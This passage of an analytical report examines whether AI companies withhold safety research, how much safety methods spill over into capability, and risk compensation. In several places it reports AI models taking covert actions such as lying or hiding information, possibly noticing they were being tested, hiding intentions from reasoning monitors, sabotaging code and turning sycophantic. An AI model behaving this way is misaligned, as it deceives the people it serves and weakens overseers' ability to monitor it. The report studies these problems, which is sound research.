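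Anthropic publishes some of its safety work as assessments of its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside a review by METR, an independent evaluator. The company keeps other work internal. On its page about voluntary commitments, it says it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks. In March 2026, staff sent the leadership an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve the company's safeguards. According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic plans to publicly explain its thinking on the subject. Outsiders would then learn its conclusions, but might not see the analysis behind them.

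OpenAI publishes some results in its system cards, the reports it releases with its models. In one example, it disclosed that during training it had accidentally graded the reasoning that some released models write before they answer. A model that is rewarded or punished for its written reasoning may learn to hide bad intentions from monitors. OpenAI reported that the problem was limited, that it had fixed the faulty rewards, and that it had found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring. A reader would need the training records and the reasoning itself to check that conclusion.

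Google DeepMind publishes almost as many safety papers as Anthropic. It has also released Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma models, which lets outsiders study a model's internals without access to Gemini, the company's main product. Its record on model reports is weaker. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust for publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late (Nolan, 2025).

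The leading Chinese developers release models more readily than safety papers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish weights, so outsiders can run interpretability experiments that they can't run on the best American models. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training, which researchers can use to see when a behaviour first appears. But downloading a model doesn't show a laboratory what its developer learned about making it safe. Z.ai, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its staff's use of its models in real time and can automatically edit suspicious outputs. The Institute found no public document describing this system.

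The low Chinese counts partly reflect a narrow definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, credits Alibaba with 125 English-language safety papers from 2019 to 2024, Tencent with 162 and Baidu with 76. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the group uses a machine-learning model to find papers and tries to include everything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Alibaba therefore looks fairly active under this broad definition and nearly inactive when only research on extreme risks is counted. Neither count shows whether a company does no research on extreme risks or does some and withholds it.

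### Google DeepMind's delays

The best-documented case of a company withholding research is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

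DeepMind reportedly imposed the embargo for commercial reasons, to stop competitors from benefiting from its work (Fortune, 2026). The embargo depended on a paper's strategic value, so it could cover safety papers, but there is no sign that DeepMind singled them out.

Some of the papers affected may well have been about safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work that made Google's models look worse than others, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second decision left users of OpenAI's models without a warning. A wish to beat OpenAI doesn't easily explain it, since Google would seem to gain by publicising a competitor's weaknesses. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a quarrel in which each company published the other's faults.

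DeepMind's safety publications fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but the fall began before the newspaper's report. DeepMind published seven in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year. A six-month embargo could produce a low count followed by a high one, because papers finished in late 2025 would appear in 2026. Such small numbers could also vary this much by chance, but they make it unlikely that DeepMind has stopped publishing safety research.

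The embargo may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks scientific talent, told Fortune that the rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions for scientists. In the year before August 2026, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They took their tacit knowledge with them, so the embargo may have led some people to join the competitors it was meant to keep their ideas from.

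### Hidden reasoning traces

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, cited reasons including competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. Hiding the full text also makes distillation harder. A few months later, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and let users read its full reasoning.

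The argument about monitoring is a safety argument for secrecy, because hiding a model's reasoning from customers makes it easier to avoid training the model on how that reasoning looks. A model working on a difficult request might write something offensive in its reasoning before giving a polite answer. If customers could see this, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to keep its reasoning polite too. The model might then learn to leave out anything its developer would dislike, including plans to deceive. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that developers should be cautious about this kind of training.

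This argument doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from vetted safety researchers. OpenAI has an internal system that reads the full reasoning of its coding agents and alerts the company when an agent seems to act against a user's intentions. An outside researcher who sees only a summary can't run the same check, because the summary may omit evidence of such behavior. Giving vetted researchers private access to the full text would address the concern about customers, though OpenAI would still have to trust them not to pass it to a competitor.

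### Reasons for withholding

Commercial rivalry is the best-documented motive for withholding information. It was the reported reason for DeepMind's embargo, and OpenAI gave it as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. It has probably reduced openness across the industry. In June 2026 The Information reported that leading AI companies were publishing less research. Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response.

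Companies also withhold research because someone could misuse it. Anthropic's staff have said that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. They weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and send difficult cases to a formal review. Advocates of selective sharing favour a similar case-by-case approach. But the company doesn't explain in detail where it draws the line, because the explanation could itself reveal something dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the review stops a paper, or whether the company ever uses concern about misuse as an excuse to protect a product.

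Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for companies to withhold research, but it is harder to document. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that companies could expose themselves to liability by disclosing records of how people use their products. A company that families are suing over suicides has a reason not to publish how often its chatbot encourages self-harm. Strauss and his co-authors also found that only 4% of papers from leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation. But the figure for leading American universities was 6%, and universities have much less to fear from such lawsuits, so most of the neglect must have another cause. Strauss and his co-authors point out that academics often can't get the data.

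The companies' written rules on safety reports also allow redactions for legal and commercial reasons. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force since April 2026, the company must send a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model to an outside reviewer. It may hide from the reviewer only what it must hide by law or to protect its legal rights. Meta's April 2026 policy allows redactions for trade secrets and legal reasons, and Meta promises to explain them where it safely can. These rules apply to reports about particular models, and neither company has adopted a comparable public rule for research papers.

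In other cases the motive seems to be avoiding embarrassment. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports claims that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained when he left in October 2024 that it was hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. This was economic and policy research, but a company could just as easily withhold an unflattering safety result, as DeepMind reportedly did.

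There is little direct evidence that companies withhold safety research because of national competition. The risk policy of Elon Musk's company xAI allows it to redact information to protect national security, public safety or intellectual property. But the Institute's count includes no xAI publications, so there is no known paper that xAI could have redacted for national security.

The clearest case of companies treating China differently is their response to distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models. They are protecting both their revenue and an American lead over China, and either motive alone would probably lead them to behave in much the same way.

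### Competitors that publish together

Commercial rivalry hasn't stopped safety research from circulating, and companies have even tested each other's products and published the results. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models at about the same time, giving a direct competitor the chance to find embarrassing faults. Both published their results, Anthropic in August. In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code or helped with fraud.

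The companies also help train and pay outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI staff jointly mentor newcomers to the field through the MATS programme, where they learn some of the tacit knowledge that papers omit. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Google DeepMind fund gives outside safety researchers between $5 million and $15 million a year.

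OpenAI has also worked with outsiders on research that shows the limits of its training methods. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers mostly from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether training can stop a model from secretly working against the people it serves. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against covert actions, such as lying or hiding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. The training didn't eliminate the behaviour, and some of the fall may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. Apollo would have struggled to do this work without OpenAI, which doesn't release either model's weights.

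*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) brought together researchers from competing companies to ask developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They warned that changes in training could make the reasoning a less reliable sign of what a model intends, and recommended that developers measure how well monitoring works and publish the results. The paper is mainly an argument, so the companies gave away few secrets by letting their staff publish it.

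None of these projects included a Chinese developer, so they are better evidence against commercial secrecy than against national secrecy. But the companies published the results, so Chinese laboratories could read them. A company determined to keep safety knowledge from China would have shared the papers privately with its American competitors instead of publishing them.

### American and Chinese co-authors

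Academics publish most of what they do, though Strauss and his co-authors note that a university working with an AI company often needs the company's approval to publish. Work done under such a condition can also lose its exemption from export controls. National rivalry is more likely to affect whom academics work with than what they publish, and joint papers are the easiest way to measure its effect on collaboration.

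Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries. They wrote over 46,000 in the decade to early 2025, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). For AI safety, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

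These figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which explains its method in its *Documentation*. A paper counts once for every pair of countries in which its authors' institutions are based. A paper by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Tsinghua therefore counts as American-British, American-Chinese and British-Chinese. Citizenship doesn't matter, so a paper by a Chinese student at Stanford and her American supervisor adds nothing to the American-Chinese count. The sources miss many papers in Chinese, and data for recent years are always incomplete. The Observatory also leaves out any year in which a pair of countries has fewer than 25 joint papers, so a steep fall could appear as missing data.

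Newer figures are mixed. The Observatory's tally for 2019 to 2024 counts 11,829 safety papers from American institutions and 6,772 from Chinese ones, with annual output growing by 66% in the United States and 365% in China. The tally doesn't count joint papers separately, but so much Chinese growth would tend to produce more of them even if each American researcher had become less willing to work with China. *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* measures joint work directly, in all areas of AI. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers, about 3%, had authors in both countries.

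*Whose fairness?* (2026) examined research on bias in AI, which some definitions of safety include. It found that the United States had 29 joint papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China.

Raw counts of joint papers can also make two large countries look closer than they are. Suppose Chinese researchers write 40% of all the AI papers from outside the United States. If Americans chose foreign co-authors at random, about 40% of their joint papers would be with China. If the real figure is 25%, China may still be their largest partner, but they work with it less than its size would suggest. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across three decades of AI papers. It finds that the United States and China have long been drifting apart in whom they write with and cite, a trend that began before the recent talk of alignment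 as a national advantage.

Knowledge can also cross borders without joint papers. The NeurIPS analysis found that Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 papers by authors at Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors. Counts of joint papers also leave out unofficial dialogues, such as one between Brookings and Tsinghua University that, according to China Focus, produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

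### What a fall in publication would prove

Suppose a company published 40 safety papers last year and 30 this year, after its chief executive gave a speech about beating China. The speech may not have caused the drop. Some of the safety team may have left for a competitor or moved to testing products before release. The company may have put its results in system cards, which most counts exclude. Its lawyers may have become more cautious, or an embargo may have delayed ten papers until next year.

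Comparing safety papers with capabilities papers rules out some of these explanations. If the same company's capabilities papers also fell by a quarter, from 200 to 150, it has probably become more secretive in general. If they fell only to 190, something has affected safety research in particular. The comparison works best when researchers know the date of a policy change and can compare the company with a similar one that made no change. Researchers should also count papers by the date they were finished, so that they don't mistake a delay in publication for a refusal to publish.

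Nobody has published such a comparison for the period since alignment became a matter of national competition. Strauss and his co-authors have the right kind of data, with 1,178 safety papers among 9,439 on generative AI. They found that safety made up a larger share of the companies' output than of the universities'. But their data end in March 2025, just before the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's embargo. The data would make a good baseline for a later study.

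Safety research is growing across the wider field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety papers at major AI conferences rose from 160 in 2023, or 1.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Universities could account for most of that growth, so it doesn't rule out secrecy at companies. The field grew eightfold in two years, while the Future of Life Institute's count for Anthropic roughly tripled and DeepMind's fell. The two sources define safety differently, but a company whose output stays level while the field grows this fast may be withholding research.

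Even if companies published fewer safety papers and just as many others, that wouldn't show whether their motive was national or commercial. A company that fears OpenAI and one that fears China would both avoid publishing a safety method, because publication reaches everyone at once. But a company worried mainly about China could still share the method privately with American competitors, while one worried about its market share would hide it from them too. The best evidence of a national motive would be a safety method that American companies shared among themselves and withheld from everyone else. Their cooperation against distillation follows that pattern, but there is no known case of them sharing an alignment or interpretability method this way.

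*Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the US government has proposed sharp limits on federally funded research with China. If the rule takes effect, researchers could study its effect on universities by comparing the number of joint American-Chinese safety papers with and without federal funding, before and after the change. A fall only among the federally funded papers would suggest that the rule caused it. It wouldn't show that officials wanted to keep safety methods from China, since the rule would cover other subjects too. To test for that motive, researchers would have to check whether officials enforced the rule more strictly against safety projects than against others.

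## Whether safety methods can be shared without sharing capability

Before publishing a safety method, a government needs to know how much the method would also help a rival build better AI. In the earlier comparison, that help makes up most of *L*, the competitive advantage that publication gives away. People who worry about capability spillover usually cite two examples, human feedback training and a discovery about how models copy patterns. Human feedback training is a clear case, but the discovery about copying is much weaker evidence than they often suggest.

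### Human feedback training

A language model in its first stage of training only learns to predict how a text continues, so it may treat a request as the start of a document. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, often did this. In one test, researchers asked it what a list in a short program was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. It answered the question in about half of its attempts, so it was able to answer, but not reliably.

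*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to fix this in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the researchers trained a scoring model, called a reward model, on the contractors' rankings of different answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score better. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

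The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Ouyang and his co-authors concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, more work on alignment was a better investment than a bigger model.

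The extra training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT probably added little knowledge. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if prompted carefully, and human feedback taught it to do them on request. The first versions of InstructGPT were worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. An official who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the method had no capability spillover, even though it had made the model far more useful.

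InstructGPT's safety gains came from the same training that made it better at following instructions. On tasks where the prompt included the relevant facts, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. But when instructed to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. A rival that adopted the method for safety would therefore also get a more useful product.

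More useful products can also speed up later research. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that such products earn money for the next round of training and can help engineers develop new models. These products can also alarm competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its attention to AI products.

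### From copying patterns to a new architecture

The interpretability example begins with induction heads, which are parts of a language model that copy patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dalloway", and the model later reads "Mrs" again. One layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Dalloway" is marked "Mrs". A later layer searches for a word marked with the current word, finds "Dalloway" and predicts it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

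Induction heads rely on attention, the part of a transformer that compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of computation because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse at language than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. In one test, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". Small models with attention got every answer right, while two existing state space designs scored 86% and 78%. On a simpler copying test, the same two designs scored 36% and 7%. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, to fix this. One component remembers the last few items and another stores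 information from the whole text. The layer multiplies their outputs to check whether two items match. H3 scored 99.8% on the first test and 100% on the second.

H3 also did better than the older state space designs on ordinary text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 scored 21.0, the older designs 24.0 and 24.9, and a transformer 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. But a hybrid that used one of the older designs scored 19.8, so most of the improvement over the transformer didn't depend on H3.

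Fu and colleagues credit the Anthropic research with inspiring their tests. They took the multiplication step from linear attention, an older form of attention that needs less computation. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) built on H3 and also based their tests partly on interpretability research. Their design matched a small transformer while using 20% less training computation. In a blog post, Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the team writes that the work "would not have been possible without" several things, including earlier models for long sequences, mathematical techniques and interpretability research. Guest and colleagues and the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quote this remark but mention only the interpretability research, which makes its contribution look larger. The papers show that interpretability research helped the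 designers see what their models lacked. The claim that nobody would have built H3 or Hyena without it is an inference.

The effect on today's models is harder to trace. An early reply to the forum post argued that no capability gain from interpretability had lasted as models grew. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap between state space models and attention, but says it was still limited because its layer processes every item by the same fixed rule. Hybrids that combine attention with layers that need less computation have since reached commercial products. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites IBM's Granite 4.0 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. RAND fears that China could gain more efficient designs of this kind from interpretability research. But researchers had combined attention with state space layers before H3, so Moonshot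 may not have benefited from the work on induction heads.

### Interpretability and training since 2025

Interpretability can also improve training by helping engineers see why a model fails at a task, so that they need fewer experiments to fix it. Engineers can also train directly on a model's internal signals, for example by penalising activations that seem to accompany lying, though the model may then learn to lie without producing those activations.

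In the discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) credits the field with better state space models, better ways of steering language models and improvements to image models. His list is probably generous, because he was defending the field against sceptics and defines interpretability broadly. Even so, he thinks the field needs more concrete successes in improving models.

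Recent work on hybrid models, which combine attention layers with layers that need less compute, could provide an example of direct capability spillover from interpretability. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares models with between 3 and 24 of these lower-compute layers for each attention layer, and judges them partly on recall, the ability that H3's designers had set out to improve. *Who Asks, Who Answers* finds that the attention layers in hybrids retrieve information, but that the other layers help determine what is retrieved. An engineer might use this finding to decide where to place the attention layers.

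Potts is also disappointed by interpretability's contribution to safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. If interpretability currently does little for either safety or capability, publishing it has small benefits and small risks. Both would probably grow as the tools improve, since researchers who could use them to reliably explain a model's deception might also be able to explain its errors in mathematics.

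### What safety benchmarks measure

These examples could be unusual. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined more broadly whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. They collected the results of dozens of language models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. The score was based on the statistical pattern that best explained the differences between models, and for chat models it accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results. They then compared each model's capability rank with its rank on a range of safety tests.

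A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and –100% that they were exactly reversed. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
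| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | –31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others for gain in text games | –49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | –66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | –87.5% |

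For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four tests in the table are therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability test is. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company can improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the authors call "safetywashing".

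The scoring method also affects how closely a safety test tracks capability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

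The study measures whether more capable models get better safety scores, which doesn't directly show which methods are safe to publish. To decide that, a government needs to know whether a safety method makes models more capable. A larger model may score higher on an ethics test, but publishing the test doesn't make anyone's model larger. Still, a high correlation between capability and a safety score is a reason for suspicion, because researchers trying to raise the score may end up doing capabilities research.

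Researchers could measure spillover more directly by applying a method to one model and testing its safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues discuss a norm of keeping the model fixed when comparing safety methods, but warn that researchers have often dropped such norms. They prefer benchmarks that are hard to improve through capability alone. Such benchmarks make sense for guiding a whole field, but someone deciding whether to publish a particular method still needs the before-and-after comparison. That comparison should include people's judgements of usefulness, since InstructGPT's gains barely showed up on standard tests.

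Supporters of scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, object to the study on the grounds that these methods could solve real safety problems even if the tests for them mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues reply that the tests don't isolate any such benefit. Both points can be true, so a poor test isn't enough reason to treat a method as capabilities research. The study also leaves out interpretability, because that field lacks established benchmarks, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

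### When the owner is the danger

Even a method with no capability spillover could help a rival do harm. An aligned system does what its developer intends, and the developer may intend to censor people or attack a neighbour. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation that the system serves. An aligned system is more helpful to a malicious principal and less likely to harm it by accident. Their examples include a totalitarian government using AI for mass surveillance.

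Human feedback training could be used for censorship. Ouyang and colleagues stress that they aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their contractors, who were following OpenAI's instructions, rather than with human values in general. A censor could use the same method but tell the contractors to mark down any answer that mentioned a banned protest. The reward model would learn this preference, and the language model would learn to avoid the subject. A censor might also use interpretability to find the activations associated with the protest and suppress them.

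A rival could also adopt only the parts of alignment that suit it. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an activist who wanted to slow AI progress, the early version suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. An army that wanted an obedient system could keep the helpfulness training and replace the refusal rules with its own.

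Withholding new alignment methods would probably do little to prevent censorship, because published methods are already good enough for much of it. Guest and colleagues report that anyone with a model's weights could largely remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. They would rather keep powerful models and large computing clusters away from malicious actors, and they think alignment work is very valuable overall. The case for withholding is stronger for methods that make military agents reliable, since an army may refuse to use an agent that often fails.

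The earlier comparison leaves out part of this danger because it counts only harm to the home country. *L* can include a rival's better weapons, but not the harm to a dissident whom the rival's government catches with a more reliable surveillance system. A government that cares about people abroad should count that harm too, along with the lives that safer AI would save there.

### Which methods spill over most

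The table ranks five kinds of safety work by how much publication would probably help a rival's capabilities. Apart from the first row, the ratings are mostly inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Help with capability | Help to a malicious owner |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback training | Large, because the model becomes much more useful | Large, because it can teach almost any preference |
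| Broad research on how models compute | Usually little, but occasionally a better design | Mostly indirect |
| Lie detectors and similar monitors | Probably small | Moderate, because the owner can trust the system with more |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Probably small | Moderate, because users can't easily get around censorship |
| Removing knowledge about weapons | None, or a small loss | Small, unless the owner uses it to remove other knowledge |

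The second row is the hardest to judge, because most papers might not help anyone build a better model, but an occasional one could halve the cost of training. In the forum discussion of H3, one participant argued that interpretability researchers should study narrow subjects, such as a model's values, because broad research mostly helps capabilities. Others replied that broad research can reveal dangers nobody knew to look for. A laboratory could reasonably publish narrow work by default and review broad findings more carefully when they suggest a cheaper way to train or run models.

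Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. But they acknowledge that this makes the findings harder to check and build on, so it will often be the wrong choice.

### Would a rival have found it anyway?

Publishing a method helps a rival less if the rival would soon have discovered it anyway. OpenAI was one of several groups working on human feedback. Researchers had used it to train simulated robots and game-playing systems by 2017, and later to improve translation, dialogue and summaries. Other groups were training models to follow instructions by using collections of standard language tasks. A capable competitor would probably have developed something like InstructGPT on its own fairly soon.

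Matching InstructGPT's quality might have taken longer. When Ouyang and his co-authors trained GPT-3 on two of those public collections, the resulting models did slightly worse than one trained simply to imitate their contractors' answers, and much worse than InstructGPT. The public tasks didn't resemble what customers asked for. OpenAI had its customers' prompts, so it could publish the method and still keep a valuable part of its advantage.

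A participant in the H3 discussion recalled that two groups of interpretability researchers had independently developed similar ways to steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Academics also rediscovered cryptographic methods that had been kept secret.

If a rival would find a whole method anyway, secrecy delays the harm and the safety benefit by the same amount. But more people are looking for ways to improve capabilities than for ways to make AI safe, so Guest and colleagues suspect that the extra capability gains from alignment research may be small. One forum participant argued that each interpretability advance would mostly serve capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier. Another replied that researchers already have several ways to solve easy problems and gain little from one more, while a single workable approach to a hard problem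 can be very valuable.

The difference could reverse a decision to keep a method secret. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publication would give a rival a $20 billion advantage and save the home country an expected $10 billion in accident losses, with both building up evenly over two years. If the rival would find the whole method after six months anyway, publishing now gives away $5 billion and saves $2.5 billion, so secrecy still looks better before counting its costs. But if the rival would find only the capability gain after six months, and not the safety benefit within the two years, publishing still gives away $5 billion but saves the full $10 billion.

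## Whether safer rivals take bigger risks

The calculations so far mostly rest on the assumption that a rival which adopts a safety method keeps all the safety it gains. If the rival responds by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation, this could shrink the benefit of publishing, cancel it, or leave everyone in more danger than before. The same worry applies to nuclear weapons, since a government with safer weapons may keep more of them on alert, but economists have debated it most in the case of cars.

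### Seat belts and pedestrians

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts how, in the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies did not account for buyers who would have wanted the devices without the law, or for drivers who had less reason to slow down because they were less likely to die in a crash.

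Peltzman's *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* concluded that fewer people died inside cars, but that increases in pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents cancelled virtually the whole benefit. Drivers reached their destinations faster, but pedestrians got nothing in return for the added risk. Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993) traces the idea to work by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970.

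Later researchers disputed Peltzman's numbers. *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* argues that he used unsuitable measures and lumped different kinds of deaths together. With these problems corrected, his own model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths hadn't changed, and there was no evidence of riskier driving. Peltzman later called the study "primitive" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

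In most areas, the extra risk people take in response to a safety measure seems small compared with the measure's benefit. NASCAR, the American stock car series, may be an exception. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports especially strong evidence of a large effect there. AI companies compete with each other as racing drivers do, so NASCAR drivers may be a better guide to their behavior than commuters, who mostly don't compete.

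### A model with one developer

A small model illustrates how better safety methods can raise the chance of a disaster, but its numbers aren't estimates.

A developer chooses a speed *r*, meaning how fast it builds and releases stronger systems, and gains *b* × *r* from it. The probability of a disaster is *r*²/(2*θ*), where *θ* is the quality of the available safety methods. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the danger, and doubling the quality of the methods halves it. A disaster costs the developer *D*, so its expected payoff is

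*b* × *r* − *D* × *r*²/(2*θ*).

The developer should speed up until a little more speed adds as much to its expected losses as to its gains. That happens when *b* = *D* × *r*/*θ*, so its best speed is

*r* = *b* × *θ*/*D*.

With *b* = 1, *D* = 5 and *θ* = 1, the developer's best speed is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 2%. If someone publishes a method that doubles *θ* to 2, the best speed rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster at that speed is 4%. If the developer kept to its old speed, the probability would fall to 1%.

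The developer's expected payoff has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but other people may not benefit. If a disaster would cost another country $1 trillion, that country's expected loss has risen from $20 billion to $40 billion. In the earlier comparison, publishing a method that halved the risk saved the home country an expected $10 billion. Here, publishing costs an expected $20 billion, before counting any competitive advantage given away.

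The bad result comes from the size of the response. When *θ* doubles, the probability of disaster falls as long as the developer speeds up by less than about 41%. In the model it speeds up by 100%, because every extra unit of speed is worth as much as the last. Other assumptions about the value of speed give different answers:

| What the developer gains by going faster | Rise in speed | Probability of disaster (2% before) |
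|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is already going as fast as it can | None | 1% |
| Each doubling of speed adds half as much as the previous doubling | 26% | 1.6% |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 41% | 2% |
| Each unit of speed adds the same amount | 100% | 4% |

*Notes on risk compensation* uses a different model, in which the developer benefits only if there is no catastrophe. The effect of safety work then depends on how bad the developer thinks a world without its AI system would be. If the developer thinks it would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone, it takes just enough extra risk to cancel any improvement in safety. If the developer thinks it would be better, as most people presumably would, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. That result also depends on the formula chosen for the probability of survival, and the post doesn't estimate how large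 the effect is for AI.

### Races between developers

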